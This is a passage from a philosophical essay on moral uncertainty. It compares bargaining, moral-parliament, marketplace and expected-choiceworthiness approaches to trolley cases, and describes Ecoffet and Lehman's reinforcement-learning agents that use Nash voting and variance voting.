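The agent doesn't need a common scale. If she multiplies the deontological row by 10, every deontological gain becomes ten times as large and every product is multiplied by 10^(1 − p), so the same option still has the highest product. The result also doesn't depend on how she counts her theories. If Sophie divides her 60% credence in utilitarianism equally between two versions that score her options identically, the factor gain^0.6 becomes gain^0.3 × gain^0.3, which has the same value.

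### Verdicts in the trolley cases

These are the gains in the three-option case with five people on the track.

| | Push one man | Divert onto two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist gain | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Deontological gain | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Pushing for certain and doing nothing both have a product of zero, because the first gives the deontologist nothing and the second gives the consequentialist nothing. Diverting has a product of 3 at every p, so only a lottery could have a higher one. If the agent pushes with probability t and otherwise diverts, the consequentialist gains 3 + t and the deontologist gains 3 − 3t. The product is then highest when t = 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. Similarly, mixing diverting with doing nothing helps only if p is below 0.25. The agent therefore diverts for certain when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, as she would under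 MEC or in a parliament that can't make partial deals.

Outside that range, the model's solution is a gamble. At p = 0.9, she pushes with probability 60% and diverts with probability 40%. The gains are then 3.6 and 1.2, and the weighted product is about 3.2. Under MEC, she should simply push.

With 1,000 people on the track, she diverts for certain when p is between 0.25 and 0.999. Below 0.25, she diverts with probability 4p, just as she would with five people on the track. So at p = 0.2, the 1,000 people have a 20% chance of dying.

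In the two-option case, pushing with probability q gives gains of (X − 1) × q and 4 × (1 − q). The product is highest when q equals p. Changing X doesn't affect this, because it multiplies every product by the same amount. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that q equals p for any two theories that disagree about two options, if the disagreement point is each theory's worst result.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
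|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, X = 5 | Do nothing 60%, divert 40% | Divert | Push 60%, divert 40% |
| Three options, X = 1,000 | Do nothing 60%, divert 40% | Divert | Divert |
| Two options, any X | Do nothing 90%, push 10% | Push 60%, do nothing 40% | Push 90%, do nothing 10% |

### Deciding a killing by lottery

An agent who is 10% sure of consequentialism would have to use something like a weighted coin that gives the man on the footbridge a 10% chance of being pushed. One advantage is that each theory's influence exactly matches the agent's credence in it, so a theory she finds 49% likely doesn't lose every time to one she finds 51% likely.

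But if the 10% chance comes up, she kills a man while 90% sure that killing him is gravely wrong. Newberry and Ord only pretend to hold a lottery, because a real one would sometimes select an option that almost every delegate rejects. It is also hard to believe that a random process could settle whether she may kill someone. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) finds lotteries unappealing because they ignore what is at stake. In Greaves's example of this problem, someone is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and very slightly better than abstaining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Under the model, she eats meat with probability 90%, though she would lose almost nothing by abstaining.

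After the coin lands, the agent is still on the bridge with the same options and credences, so under the model she should toss again. She can treat the first toss as binding, but she needs a reason from outside the model to do so.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own criticism is that the model doesn't distinguish a lottery from a real compromise. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to give his charitable budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. The model can recommend this even when each further pound does as much good as the last, whereas MEC would then recommend giving everything to one cause unless the two tied. But the model also rates it just as good for James to toss a suitably weighted coin and give the whole budget to the winning cause, and people who want to split their donations don't usually consider the coin toss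 just as good.

A similar case can arise on the footbridge. Suppose p is 0.5 and X is 5, so the model recommends a fair coin toss between pushing and doing nothing. The toss is worth −3 on consequentialism and −2 on deontology. Now suppose the agent could instead wrench a heavy rucksack from the man, breaking his arm, and throw it onto the track to slow the trolley. Three people would die instead of five, and the assault would score −2 on deontology, half as bad as pushing him. This option has the same scores as the toss, so the model ranks them equally. Yet the toss always produces the worst result on one of her theories, and throwing the rucksack never does.

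The model treats them alike because of the order in which it does its sums. Choosing the highest product is equivalent to choosing the highest value of:

p × log(consequentialist gain) + (1 − p) × log(deontological gain)

Taking logarithms makes each extra unit of gain count for less, so the agent avoids leaving either theory with very little. But she averages each theory's gain over the coin toss before she takes its logarithm, so her caution applies only to which theory is true and not to the risk from the toss.

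Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer MEC's treatment of these cases. MEC never ranks a lottery above all the options in it. A defender of lotteries might reply that if everyone in James's position tossed a coin, the causes would end up sharing the money anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that we should work out what is appropriate for one person before asking which policies would work well for a population.

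### If the bargainers fail to agree

All these verdicts depend on the disagreement point, which so far has been each theory's worst result. The agent could instead suppose that a failure to agree leads to a lottery that picks one theory to choose the option, with each theory's chance equal to her credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the random dictator point. She could also suppose that she does nothing if the bargainers fail to agree. The table shows the results for the three-option case.

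| Disagreement point | Diverts for certain at X = 5 | Diverts for certain at X = 1,000 | Solution at X = 5, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst undominated results | p from 0.25 to 0.75 | p from 0.25 to 0.999 | Push 60%, divert 40% |
| A draw between the theories | p from 0.41 to 0.59 | p from 0.43 to 0.97 | Push 84%, divert 16% |
| Doing nothing | Never | Never | Do nothing |

When the disagreement point is a random draw, the agent is less inclined to compromise at X = 5. At p = 0.9, the consequentialist would win the draw nine times out of ten, so he expects to lose little if bargaining breaks down and concedes less.

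If the disagreement point is doing nothing, which is already the best option according to deontology, every alternative leaves the deontologist worse off and is therefore ineligible. The agent lets everyone on the track die, however many there are, even if her credence in the constraint against killing is one in a million. This is as extreme as any result MEC gives when killing has infinite disvalue. Yet doing nothing is also the most literal choice of disagreement point, because it is what happens if someone can't make up her mind while a trolley is approaching.

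Using each theory's worst result as the baseline also causes a problem if the agent includes options that nobody would choose. Suppose there are two men on the bridge, and she could push both although one would be enough. Pushing both scores −2 on consequentialism and −8 on deontology, so pushing one man is better on both theories. But including this option lowers the deontologist's baseline from −4 to −8, which weakens his position. At p = 0.7, the solution changes from diverting for certain to pushing one man with a probability of about 73%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by ignoring dominated options when they set the baseline, as they also suggest for normalisation in the grant-making example.

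The repair doesn't help when an undominated option disappears. At p = 0.4 and X = 5, the agent diverts for certain. If the large man then leaves the bridge, she can no longer push him, so the worst remaining result for deontology is diverting, at −1 instead of −4, and she diverts with a probability of only 40%. Nash's condition about removing options doesn't prevent this change because it applies only when the disagreement point stays the same.

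Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also work out when a theory with very little credence can win outright. Apply their condition to the two-option case, with p close to zero. The agent pushes for certain if:

p/(1 − p) > (4 ÷ D) × (C ÷ (X − 1))

D is how much better pushing is than the disagreement point on deontology, and C is the same difference on consequentialism. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, D is zero and the condition never holds. But suppose that X is 5 and that a failure to agree would score −5 on consequentialism and −404 on deontology, which is as bad as pushing 101 men. D is then 400 and C is 4. The deontologist would lose so much from a failure to agree that he accepts almost any deal, and the agent pushes for certain once p is above about 1%.

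So swamping is still possible in the model, but the danger now comes from the disagreement point, which the agent has to choose herself, rather than from the theories' scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say their approach resists fanaticism somewhat better than MEC does but isn't immune, and they don't know whether the real-life cases that worry people meet their condition.

Greaves notes that the model also has a problem when the agent gives some credence to a theory on which nothing matters. That theory gains nothing from any option, so every product is zero and the model can hardly recommend anything. Under MEC, such a theory adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

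In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below a version of MEC that normalises the theories, for instance by equalising their variances over the undominated options. Their main reasons were that the bargaining model is indifferent between lotteries and compromises, and that its verdicts can change when the agent considers two choices together, as Jenny does when she must decide both whether to kill and where to donate. They thought the best argument for ranking bargaining higher would appeal to fanaticism. By 2024 they were less sure, and in the abstract of the final version they called it an open question which approach is superior.

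The earlier ranking still seems hard for someone on the footbridge to reject. In the three-option case at X = 1,000, she diverts over almost the same range of p whether she equalises the variances or uses bargaining. Outside that range, MEC recommends a single option, while bargaining recommends a gamble.

### A market instead of a negotiation

Kaczmarek and colleagues start with a case about donations. Jane is torn between a theory on which she should give her whole fortune to a deworming charity and one on which she should give it all to local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, as some large donors appear to do. MEC rarely supports such a split. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory, and on each theory a dollar to the favoured charity is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. Every dollar she moves to deworming then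 raises the credence-weighted average value, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming.

But an agent can't use proportional division to decide whether to push someone off a bridge. If she is 10% sure that she ought to push George, the man with the heavy backpack, she can't carry out a tenth of a push. An intermediate option might not help. Suppose she could dangle his legs over the track, so that he survives and the trolley kills one of the two strangers instead of both. She would still be violating his rights and using him as a mere means, so she wouldn't be partly complying with the theory that forbids pushing him.

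Even when resources can be divided between theories, dividing them can be wasteful. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the donations cancel out. Spending it all on malaria nets would be better on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues value the split at 0 and the nets at 3 on each theory.

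Their solution, which they call Moral Marketplace Theory, gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. The disagreement point is what happens if each spends its own share. If a contract would produce gains, the Nash solution determines its terms. The representatives of Jane's two theories about procreation agree to buy nets.

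When the agent can't divide anything, each theory's representative instead gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The winner chooses what the agent does, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. If they make none, the winner chooses the option ranked highest by the theory they represent, so the disagreement point is a lottery over the theories' top-ranked options.

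Kaczmarek and colleagues use this to answer the cases that make MEC attractive, in which the sensible choice isn't the best on any theory. In their example, giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and a flood is coming. The agent can fully protect either shaft, or leave both alone and save some of each species. She splits her credence equally between Peter Singer's view, on which saving a canary is as good as saving a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it is a quarter as good.

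| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts alone | 16 | 8 |
| An even draw between the views | 15 | 7.5 |

Both representatives would rather leave both shafts alone than have the draw, so they agree to leave them alone. So an agent can hedge without MEC. The marketplace can even lead an agent to hedge when MEC wouldn't. If these scores share a scale, protecting the canaries averages 12.5 and leaving both shafts alone averages 12, so an agent following MEC would protect the canaries.

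They also question the analogy with factual uncertainty that supports MEC. A gambler can measure every possible result in dollars, but moral theories may have no shared measure. They add that, when people are unsure about morality, looking for the best compromise between their theories is more attractive than looking for the best gamble. They don't claim that either point refutes MEC. The second point is weak in the two-option case, where there is no compromise to find.

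The representatives have nothing to trade in George's case. Kaczmarek and colleagues let the agent either hold the draw or, as in the parliament, do whatever the draw would most probably select. They defend the second policy by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite plan.

In the three-option case, this approach settles what the parliament's rules left open. Suppose X is 5 and representatives can make partial promises, such as diverting in half the cases they win. They agree to divert for certain when p is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, the Nash solution leaves the choice partly to chance. If the agent then takes the most probable option, she does nothing when p is below about 0.19, diverts when it is between 0.19 and 0.81, and pushes when it is higher.

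These figures come from the unweighted Nash product, which does not use credences as exponents. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this version and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes. It matters here because the result depends on how the agent counts her theories. At p = 0.8, the representatives settle on a 47% chance of pushing and a 53% chance of diverting, so she diverts. If she divides consequentialism into two identical copies, each with its own representative, the chance of pushing rises to 56% and she pushes. Restoring the exponents would fix this problem, which is the same as Sophie's, but the agent's credences would then count twice, once in the draw and once in the product.

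The marketplace does better with optional sacrifices. In another example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and could use the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes common-sense morality, which permits either choice, but gives some credence to Singer's view that he must donate. The common-sense representative is indifferent, so Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that George may give everything, or give only the share that belongs to Singer's view and buy a car with the rest. MEC can imply that he should give it all.

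### Theories as property owners

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a related model that also applies to theories the Nash solution can't handle. Nash's method requires every theory to rank gambles by their average score, but some deontological theories don't. An absolutist, for example, may refuse any increase in the chance of killing, whatever the benefit. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that moral rules apply mainly to intentional acts, and that adding risk changes what kind of act someone performs, not just how likely she is to break a rule.

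Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to scarcity in economics. A surgeon torn between utilitarianism and deontology has to choose between them only because organs are scarce. If she had plenty, both theories would forbid killing a patient for his organs. Markets deal with scarcity by giving people property and letting them trade, so Lloyd gives each theory a share of the agent's resources and lets the theories' representatives trade with each other.

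To settle the terms of a trade, he tentatively replaces the Nash solution with a rule he calls Position Maximin. It is limited to deals that everyone finds at least as good as no deal and that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. A bargainer's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of these deals that she ranks no higher than that one. The rule selects the deal that makes the least satisfied bargainer as satisfied as possible. If three deals qualify and, from best to worst, one bargainer ranks them X, Y, Z, another Z, Y, X and a third Y, X, Z, the rule selects Y because nobody ranks it last.

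Because the rule uses only rankings, an absolutist can take part. In the three-option case at p = 0.6 and X = 5, suppose the deontologist cares above all about avoiding any chance of pushing. Without a deal, the draw gives a 60% chance that the agent pushes the man. Diverting removes that chance, and the consequentialist also prefers it to the draw. If the bargainers can choose only among the three definite options, diverting is the only deal both will accept.

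For choices like the footbridge, Lloyd has the agent draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each theory's representative owns a stretch of that range equal in length to the agent's credence in the theory, and whoever owns the number drawn decides what the agent does. Representatives can trade their stretches or make promises before the draw. With only two options and nothing else to trade, they can't improve on the draw, so the agent again pushes with probability p.

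In Lloyd's model, the size of a theory's scores doesn't matter. If the agent moves all her credence in a theory to a version that multiplies every score by 100, her decisions stay the same. Lloyd accepts this because he doubts that anyone can compare units of value between theories. When Laura says that stealing from corporations now strikes her as much worse than it used to, he takes her to mean that it is a larger multiple of some benchmark wrong within her own outlook. This explains more than a change in rank would, because a multiple also measures how much worse the stealing seems. But an agent on the footbridge could use either killing or letting die as her benchmark, so she still faces the earlier choice between two anchors.

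## Deciding one case or a policy for many

If an agent on the footbridge also has another decision to make, one bargainer can concede on the killing in exchange for getting its way on the other decision. The verdict on the killing may then change even though the footbridge case itself is the same.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is a far better use of the money. Under common-sense morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better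 than reducing extinction risk.

Suppose Jenny takes the choices one at a time and uses each theory's worst result as the disagreement point. Each choice has two options on which her theories disagree, so under the bargaining model she should toss a fair coin for each. On utilitarianism, little is at stake in the killing and a great deal in the donation, but she can't compare the two while she considers only one of them.

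If she takes the choices together, she has four options.

| Combined option | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality | Gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, give to extinction risk | 10 | −10 | 20 and 0 | 0 |
| Let two die, give to extinction risk | 9 | 9 | 19 and 19 | 361 |
| Kill one, give to the homeless | −9 | −9 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Let two die, give to the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 and 20 | 0 |

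The third option is worse than the second on both theories. Among the other three, each theory's worst score is −10, so an option's gain is its score plus 10. Jenny's credences are equal, so she can rank the options by multiplying their gains without exponents. Letting two die and giving to extinction risk has by far the highest product, and no lottery has a higher one. Adding even a 1% chance of the first option changes the gains to 19.01 and 18.81, which lowers the product to about 358.

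The two coin tosses would have made all four options equally likely, for an expected value of (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0 on both utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The bargain is worth 9 on both. One time in four, the coins would have led Jenny to kill someone and give the money to the homeless, which goes against each theory on the issue that matters more under it.

Greaves reaches the same compromise from a different disagreement point, a random draw between the theories' favourite options. The draw is worth 0 on each theory, and letting two die while donating to reduce extinction risk is the only one of the four options that is better than the draw on both theories.

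Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that the model responds to stakes *within* a theory, meaning how important a choice is on that theory compared with the other choices being considered. The bargainers never compare a utilitarian point with a common-sense one. When Jenny considers only one choice, they have nothing to compare it with.

### Why MEC is less affected

MEC avoids the problem if Jenny has a fixed exchange rate between her theories. On the scores in the table, killing one gains 1 point on utilitarianism and loses 19 on common-sense morality, wherever the money goes. She can therefore decide whether to kill without considering the donation, and the best pair of choices combines the best choice on each issue. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that her theories must treat the two issues as separable. This condition fails if, on one of her theories, a killer owes her savings to the victim's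 family.

But the exchange rate has to stay fixed. Suppose Jenny instead equalises the ranges over whatever options she is considering, and her credence in utilitarianism, p, is 0.6.

| Method at p = 0.6 | Each choice separately | Both choices together |
|---|---|---|
| MEC, scores as they stand | Let two die, extinction risk | Let two die, extinction risk |
| MEC, equal range | Kill one, extinction risk | Let two die, extinction risk |
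| Bargaining | 60% chance of killing, 60% chance of extinction risk | Let two die, extinction risk |

If Jenny makes each choice separately, she has only two options each time, so equalising the theories' ranges leads her to follow the likelier theory, utilitarianism, both times. If she makes the choices together, the ranges are already equal at 20 points, so the scores don't change. The version of MEC that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred to bargaining normalises the theories in this general way. Their objection therefore seems to count against that version too, unless Jenny normalises over a wider set of options than the ones she faces.

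### What a constraint can buy

In the joint bargain, Jenny's common-sense morality concedes the donation in exchange for keeping the constraint against killing. It loses 1 point and avoids a possible loss of 19. The bargain is the same for any credence in utilitarianism (p) between 0.05 and 0.95, so even an agent who is 90% sure of utilitarianism lets the two die. If the same agent decided about the killing separately, she would kill with a probability of 90%. At p = 0.96, the joint bargain includes a 20% chance of killing.

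Plant describes a similar trade over meat between classical utilitarianism and a deontological theory with a strong duty not to harm and a weak duty to help. The agent gives up meat, as the deontologist wants, and in return does more charity work than she otherwise would.

Respecting the constraint against killing sacrifices little utilitarian value in Jenny's case, because killing one person to save two gains only one point on utilitarianism. Suppose that, all else equal, X people would die instead of two, so that killing one gains X − 1 points. With equal credences, the bargain protects the one person as long as X is no more than 20. Above that, the killing matters more on utilitarianism than the donation does, so the utilitarian gain from the donation no longer makes up for forgoing the killing. With 101 people at risk, the bargain includes about a 40% chance of killing. The number of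 lives therefore affects the verdict here, though it never did when the agent bargained over a killing by itself.

A policy for several footbridge cases can have a similar effect. Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent knows that she will face one case with five people on the track and another with 1,000. If she bargains over each case separately, she pushes with 60% probability in both, but if she bargains over them together, she pushes only to save the 1,000. Pushing scores −4 on deontology in either case, so the deontologist doesn't mind which killing to prevent, but the consequentialist cares far more about saving the 1,000. The joint bargain is the same for any p from 0.5 to about 0.996.

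A policy for many cases helps only when the cases differ in how much is at stake on each theory, because otherwise there is nothing to trade between the theories. If she expects ten identical cases with five people on the track, then under the bargain at p = 0.6 she pushes in six and stands by in four. This replaces a lottery in each case with a fixed quota, and it is hard to see how she could justify it to the six men she pushed.

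A theory's bargainer may also have to concede a lot to secure a constraint. If the theory treats killing as incomparably grave, its bargainer would concede every other issue to prevent one killing. An agent who was half sure of that theory might then live as a utilitarian in every other respect. A deontologist could also object that some concessions are themselves wrong. Her theory may let her give up a preferred charity but forbid her to break a promise to one person to secure another's safety.

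### Keeping the bargain

Suppose that instead of making both decisions at once, Jenny gives away the money on Monday and decides whether to kill on Tuesday. By Tuesday, the utilitarian bargainer already has the donation he wanted. If she starts a new negotiation over the one remaining choice, she will again have to toss a coin to decide whether to kill someone, so the compromise works only if Monday's agreement still binds her on Tuesday.

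Plant suggests that the prospect of future dealings would keep the sides cooperative. The stronger one could impose its will today, but the weaker one would then refuse to help it later. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have a similar reason not to cheat, because they will meet again. The prospect of future dealings gives little protection to a constraint that comes up only once, or in the last decision of a series.

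Jenny could resolve to keep the agreement. Gustafsson considers this strategy, called resolute choice, as a defence of My Favourite Theory, and he has two objections to it. An agent who sticks to her original plan must ignore any moral evidence she has received since she made it. She must also treat the time when she made the plan as special, and he sees no reason why it should be. The first objection doesn't apply to Jenny if she has learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday. The second still does, although people who keep promises also let a past decision settle what they do now, and few of them find this puzzling.

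### How much to include

Whether Jenny might kill someone therefore depends on whether she happens to think about her charitable budget at the same time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small and grand worlds. A small-world description of a decision leaves out the agent's other choices, and a grander one includes more of them. In principle the grandest description is the right one, but nobody could use it. A practical method should therefore give roughly the same answer under many smaller descriptions, but bargaining can give very different answers depending on which choices are included.

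Lloyd calls this the problem of scenario individuation and thinks defenders of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model would need a principled way to divide life into separate choices. The same difficulty arose for My Favourite Theory, which needs a principled way to count theories.

Plant is less troubled. He imagines a student with 40% credence in a theory that puts existential risk first and 60% in one that puts poverty first. She has to choose a career and decide where to donate. If she divides each in proportion to her credences, she spends 40% of her working life on existential risk and 60% on poverty, and probably succeeds in neither. If she settles both questions together, she might specialise in one field and give most of her spare money to the other. Plant thinks this only shows that planning a life is complicated, as it would be for someone with no moral doubts.

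That is reasonable for careers, where a student who considers too little ends up with a clumsy plan. It is less reassuring in Jenny's case, where her narrower view of the problem gives someone a 50% chance of being killed. The complexity of planning also doesn't explain why a method should give such different answers to people who disagree only about how much to plan at once.

Deciding everything at once would avoid an arbitrary boundary. Newberry and Ord consider convening the moral parliament once, to settle every choice the agent could face in her life, but nobody could foresee all those choices, let alone work out what the delegates would agree about them.

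Even a rough attempt would require her to estimate how likely she is to face each choice. Suppose Jenny makes her plan early in life, when she is sure she will have $1 million to give but sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever having to choose between killing one and letting two die. With the same scores and equal credences, the bargain still forbids the killing. But a promise not to kill is now worth very little in the negotiation, because she will probably never face that choice. The common-sense bargainer no longer gives up the donation in return, and the money has about a 49% chance of going to the homeless.

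### Cycles and dominated sequences

Deciding separately has further costs for a parliament. Newberry and Ord describe one that comes from the Condorcet paradox, in which majority votes between pairs of options lead round in a circle. Their example uses abstract options, but the three-option case with five people on the track fits the same pattern. Suppose the agent has one-third credence in each of these theories:

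| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
| A theory that permits redirecting a threat but not using a person | Divert | Do nothing | Push |
| A theory that forbids all killing and counts the victims | Do nothing | Push | Divert |

The last theory ranks pushing above diverting because pushing kills one person and diverting kills two. If the agent can only push or divert, the first and third groups of delegates outvote the second, so she pushes. If she can only divert or do nothing, the first two groups outvote the third, so she diverts. If she can only do nothing or push, the last two groups outvote the first, so she does nothing. Pushing therefore beats diverting, diverting beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats pushing. My Favourite Option produces the same cycle.

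The circle can harm someone who sets a policy in stages. Suppose the agent writes standing orders for railway staff, and the current order is to do nothing. Her parliament votes to replace it with an order to divert, then with an order to push, and then with the original order to do nothing. If each change costs money that would be better spent on something else according to all three theories, she ends up with her original order and less money. A single debate on all three options would avoid the circle, although the delegates would still have to find a compromise.

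A parliament that votes on each motion separately can also choose badly even when its votes don't form a circle. Suppose delegates for three theories with equal credence vote on three unrelated motions, one of which is to kill one person to save two. Each motion scores +1 on two theories and −10 on the third, which is a different theory each time. All three pass by two to one. The combined result scores 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 on every theory, whereas rejecting all three would have scored 0. If the delegates had debated the motions together, they could have agreed to reject them all.

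Newberry and Ord trace this fault to the fact that a theory's seats depend on credence and not on stakes, which is also what protects the parliament from fanaticism. Combining more decisions reduces the problem, and combining all of them removes it, but then nobody can work out what the parliament would decide. They compare this dilemma to the one in MEC about whether to normalise theories over the available options or over all possible ones.

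Gustafsson shows that the Borda rule and variance normalisation over the available options share the parliament's fault. MEC avoids it even if its exchange rate is arbitrary, as long as the agent never changes the rate. This gives a sceptic about comparisons some reason to pick a rate and keep to it. She might pick a bad one, but at least her choices would not combine into something that all her theories reject.

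### When to convene the parliament

Newberry and Ord settle on the common-sense rule that an agent should convene her parliament for decisions that intuitively call for it, such as those with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. They point out that rival approaches also take the decision as given, without explaining how to identify one.

The rule spares her from debating trivial choices, but it doesn't help Jenny. Both of Jenny's choices have serious stakes and clear options, so the rule lets her hold either one debate or two, and which she does may determine whether she kills someone. The comparison with rival approaches is also too generous to the parliament. An agent who uses MEC with a fixed exchange rate can leave the boundaries of a decision vague because they rarely affect the answer. They often affect a parliament's answer, so a parliament needs a rule for which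 choices to debate together as well as one for when to debate.

In practice, an agent can look for signs that she has drawn the boundary too narrowly:

- The procedure ends in a lottery, or the larger side simply wins, because there are only two options and nothing to trade.
- Her theories disagree about which of her pending decisions is the most important. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that, in a series of choices, each one should give priority to the theory on which it has higher stakes than the others.
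- Two decisions draw on the same money or time, as the student's career and donations do.
- She expects to face the same type of choice again with different numbers of lives at stake, as a doctor who allocates scarce treatment would.
- Looking back over several verdicts, she can find another set of choices that all her theories would have preferred.

Widening the decision won't always help. If the killing is the most important issue on both theories, neither theory would favor conceding it in exchange for anything else. Someone already on a footbridge with a trolley approaching also has no time to review her other commitments. If she wants to keep a constraint by making concessions on other issues, she has to settle on that trade beforehand.

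## Software agents that face trolley problems under moral uncertainty

A software agent can only follow a procedure that someone has specified, so its designers have to decide beforehand how it will handle conflicts between moral theories. The three-option case comes from an early attempt to do this, in which Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built agents with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward.

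### Trolleys on a grid

The agent can move up, down, left or right on a small grid while a trolley rolls towards X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track. In some versions, the agent can also push a large man onto the main track.

For each practice run, Ecoffet and Lehman drew X at random from 1 to 10 and gave the agent randomly chosen credences as part of its input, so they could later change the credences without retraining it. They then recorded what the agent did for each combination of 300 values of p and 300 values of X.

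Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is easy to program, because the agent's reward can be the average of the theories' scores, weighted by credence. But MEC requires those scores to be on a common scale, so Ecoffet and Lehman developed two methods that don't.

### Two ways to vote

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. At every step, each network casts votes of any size for or against each possible move. The agent multiplies each network's votes by its credence in that network's theory and makes the move with the highest total. Each network has a fixed budget of votes for the whole run and learns to vote to get the best results for its own theory. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Unlike the parties in Nash's bargaining model, these voters can't make agreements.

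Each theory has the same voting budget, and its credence affects only how much its votes count. Budgets proportional to credence could have recreated Sophie's problem. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. A deontology with 40% of the budget casts √0.4, or about 0.63 votes, and loses to a consequentialism with 60%, which casts √0.6, or about 0.77. If the designer splits the deontology into two versions with 20% each, they cast about 0.89 votes between them and win.

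Variance voting doesn't allow tactics. For each theory, a network estimates the total score that would follow from each move, given what the agent will actually do afterwards. The theory's vote for a move is then:

credence × (score for the move − average score for all available moves) ÷ σ

Here σ² is the variance of the theory's scores across the available moves, averaged over all the situations the agent encounters. This differs from rescaling the theories separately for each decision, because σ stays the same when X changes.

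Ecoffet and Lehman prove that if Nash voters had to vote in proportion to their theories' real preferences, they would cast the same votes as under variance voting. The proof assumes that votes have a quadratic cost and that the sequence of situations is fixed.

### When the number of lives made a difference

In the classic case, diverting kills one person and scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −X on consequentialism and 0 on deontology. Nash voting followed whichever theory had more credence, however many people (X) were on the track, because with only one dilemma, neither theory gains by saving part of its voting budget. Each spends its whole budget on its preferred option, however much is at stake.

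Ecoffet and Lehman then put two dilemmas in each run without refilling the budgets. The voters couldn't tell during the first dilemma how many people would be at risk in the second. The number of people at risk in the first dilemma now had some effect on that decision, because a voter with little at stake did better to save its budget for a second dilemma that would probably matter more. Jenny's bargainers gained similarly from considering two choices together, but these voters did so without making a deal.

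Variance voting responded to the number of lives even in a single dilemma. A simplified calculation that treats the whole run as one choice shows why. When X varies evenly from 1 to 10, dividing by σ has the same effect as multiplying the deontological scores by about 5.2 in every case. The agent then diverts when p is above 0.84 at X = 2, above 0.57 at X = 5 and above 0.37 at X = 10. Rescaling the theories separately for each case would have made the cut-off 0.5 every time.

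The cut-offs depend on which cases the scale covers, as with any scale set over many cases. If X had varied from 1 to 100 in training, the cut-off for saving ten people would have been about 0.86 instead of 0.37.

### When the agent compromised

In the three-option case, Nash voting never chose to divert, apart from a few minor artefacts. The voter with more credence can always outvote the other, so it has no need to accept its second choice. Newberry and Ord's pretended lottery is meant to prevent this by making the larger voter believe it could lose.

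Ecoffet and Lehman also trained voters that had no information about their opponent's theory. They randomly assigned each voter to consequentialism, deontology or an "altered deontology" that swaps the scores for pushing and diverting. When they later matched consequentialism against ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes compromised by diverting the trolley. They concluded that Nash voting fails to compromise partly because each voter normally learns to counter a specific opponent perfectly.

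Variance voting chose to divert whenever the credences were fairly close, and it did so more often as X increased. Its votes must reflect that diverting is nearly as good as the best option on both theories. On the simplified calculation, the agent diverts at X = 5 when p is between about 0.31 and 0.80, and at X = 10 when p is between about 0.14 and 0.80. The upper limit stays the same because σ does not change. Rescaling each case separately had made the agent more reluctant to push, rather than divert, when more people were on the main track.

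### The doomsday option

For the third experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman returned to the classic case and added a button that harms a very large number of people.

| | Divert onto one person | Do nothing, and X people die | Press the doomsday button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank the button last, and the agent never pressed it. But under variance voting, adding the button made the agent let the X people die in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The button's consequentialist score of −300 greatly increases the variance of that theory's scores, so dividing by σ shrinks the difference between one death and X deaths. The deontological scores shrink too, but much less. On the simplified calculation, the button raises the cut-off for diverting at X = 5 from 0.57 to 0.89.

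Nash voting was unaffected, because a tactical voter doesn't waste votes opposing an option that nobody supports.

Abdullah's rat study distorted his choice of grants in the same way, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dealt with the distortion by ignoring dominated options. Ecoffet and Lehman consider this remedy but doubt that it works in general. If the agent also had a tiny credence in a theory that favoured doomsday, the button would no longer be dominated, and the distortion would return.

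They suspect that no voting method avoids every such fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system can't meet both of the following conditions unless one predetermined voter always gets its way:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the system does not choose B.
- If the system chooses A over B, adding another option does not make it choose B.

Variance voting meets the first condition and fails the second. They think Nash voting does the reverse, though they haven't proved it.

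### Decisions that take several steps

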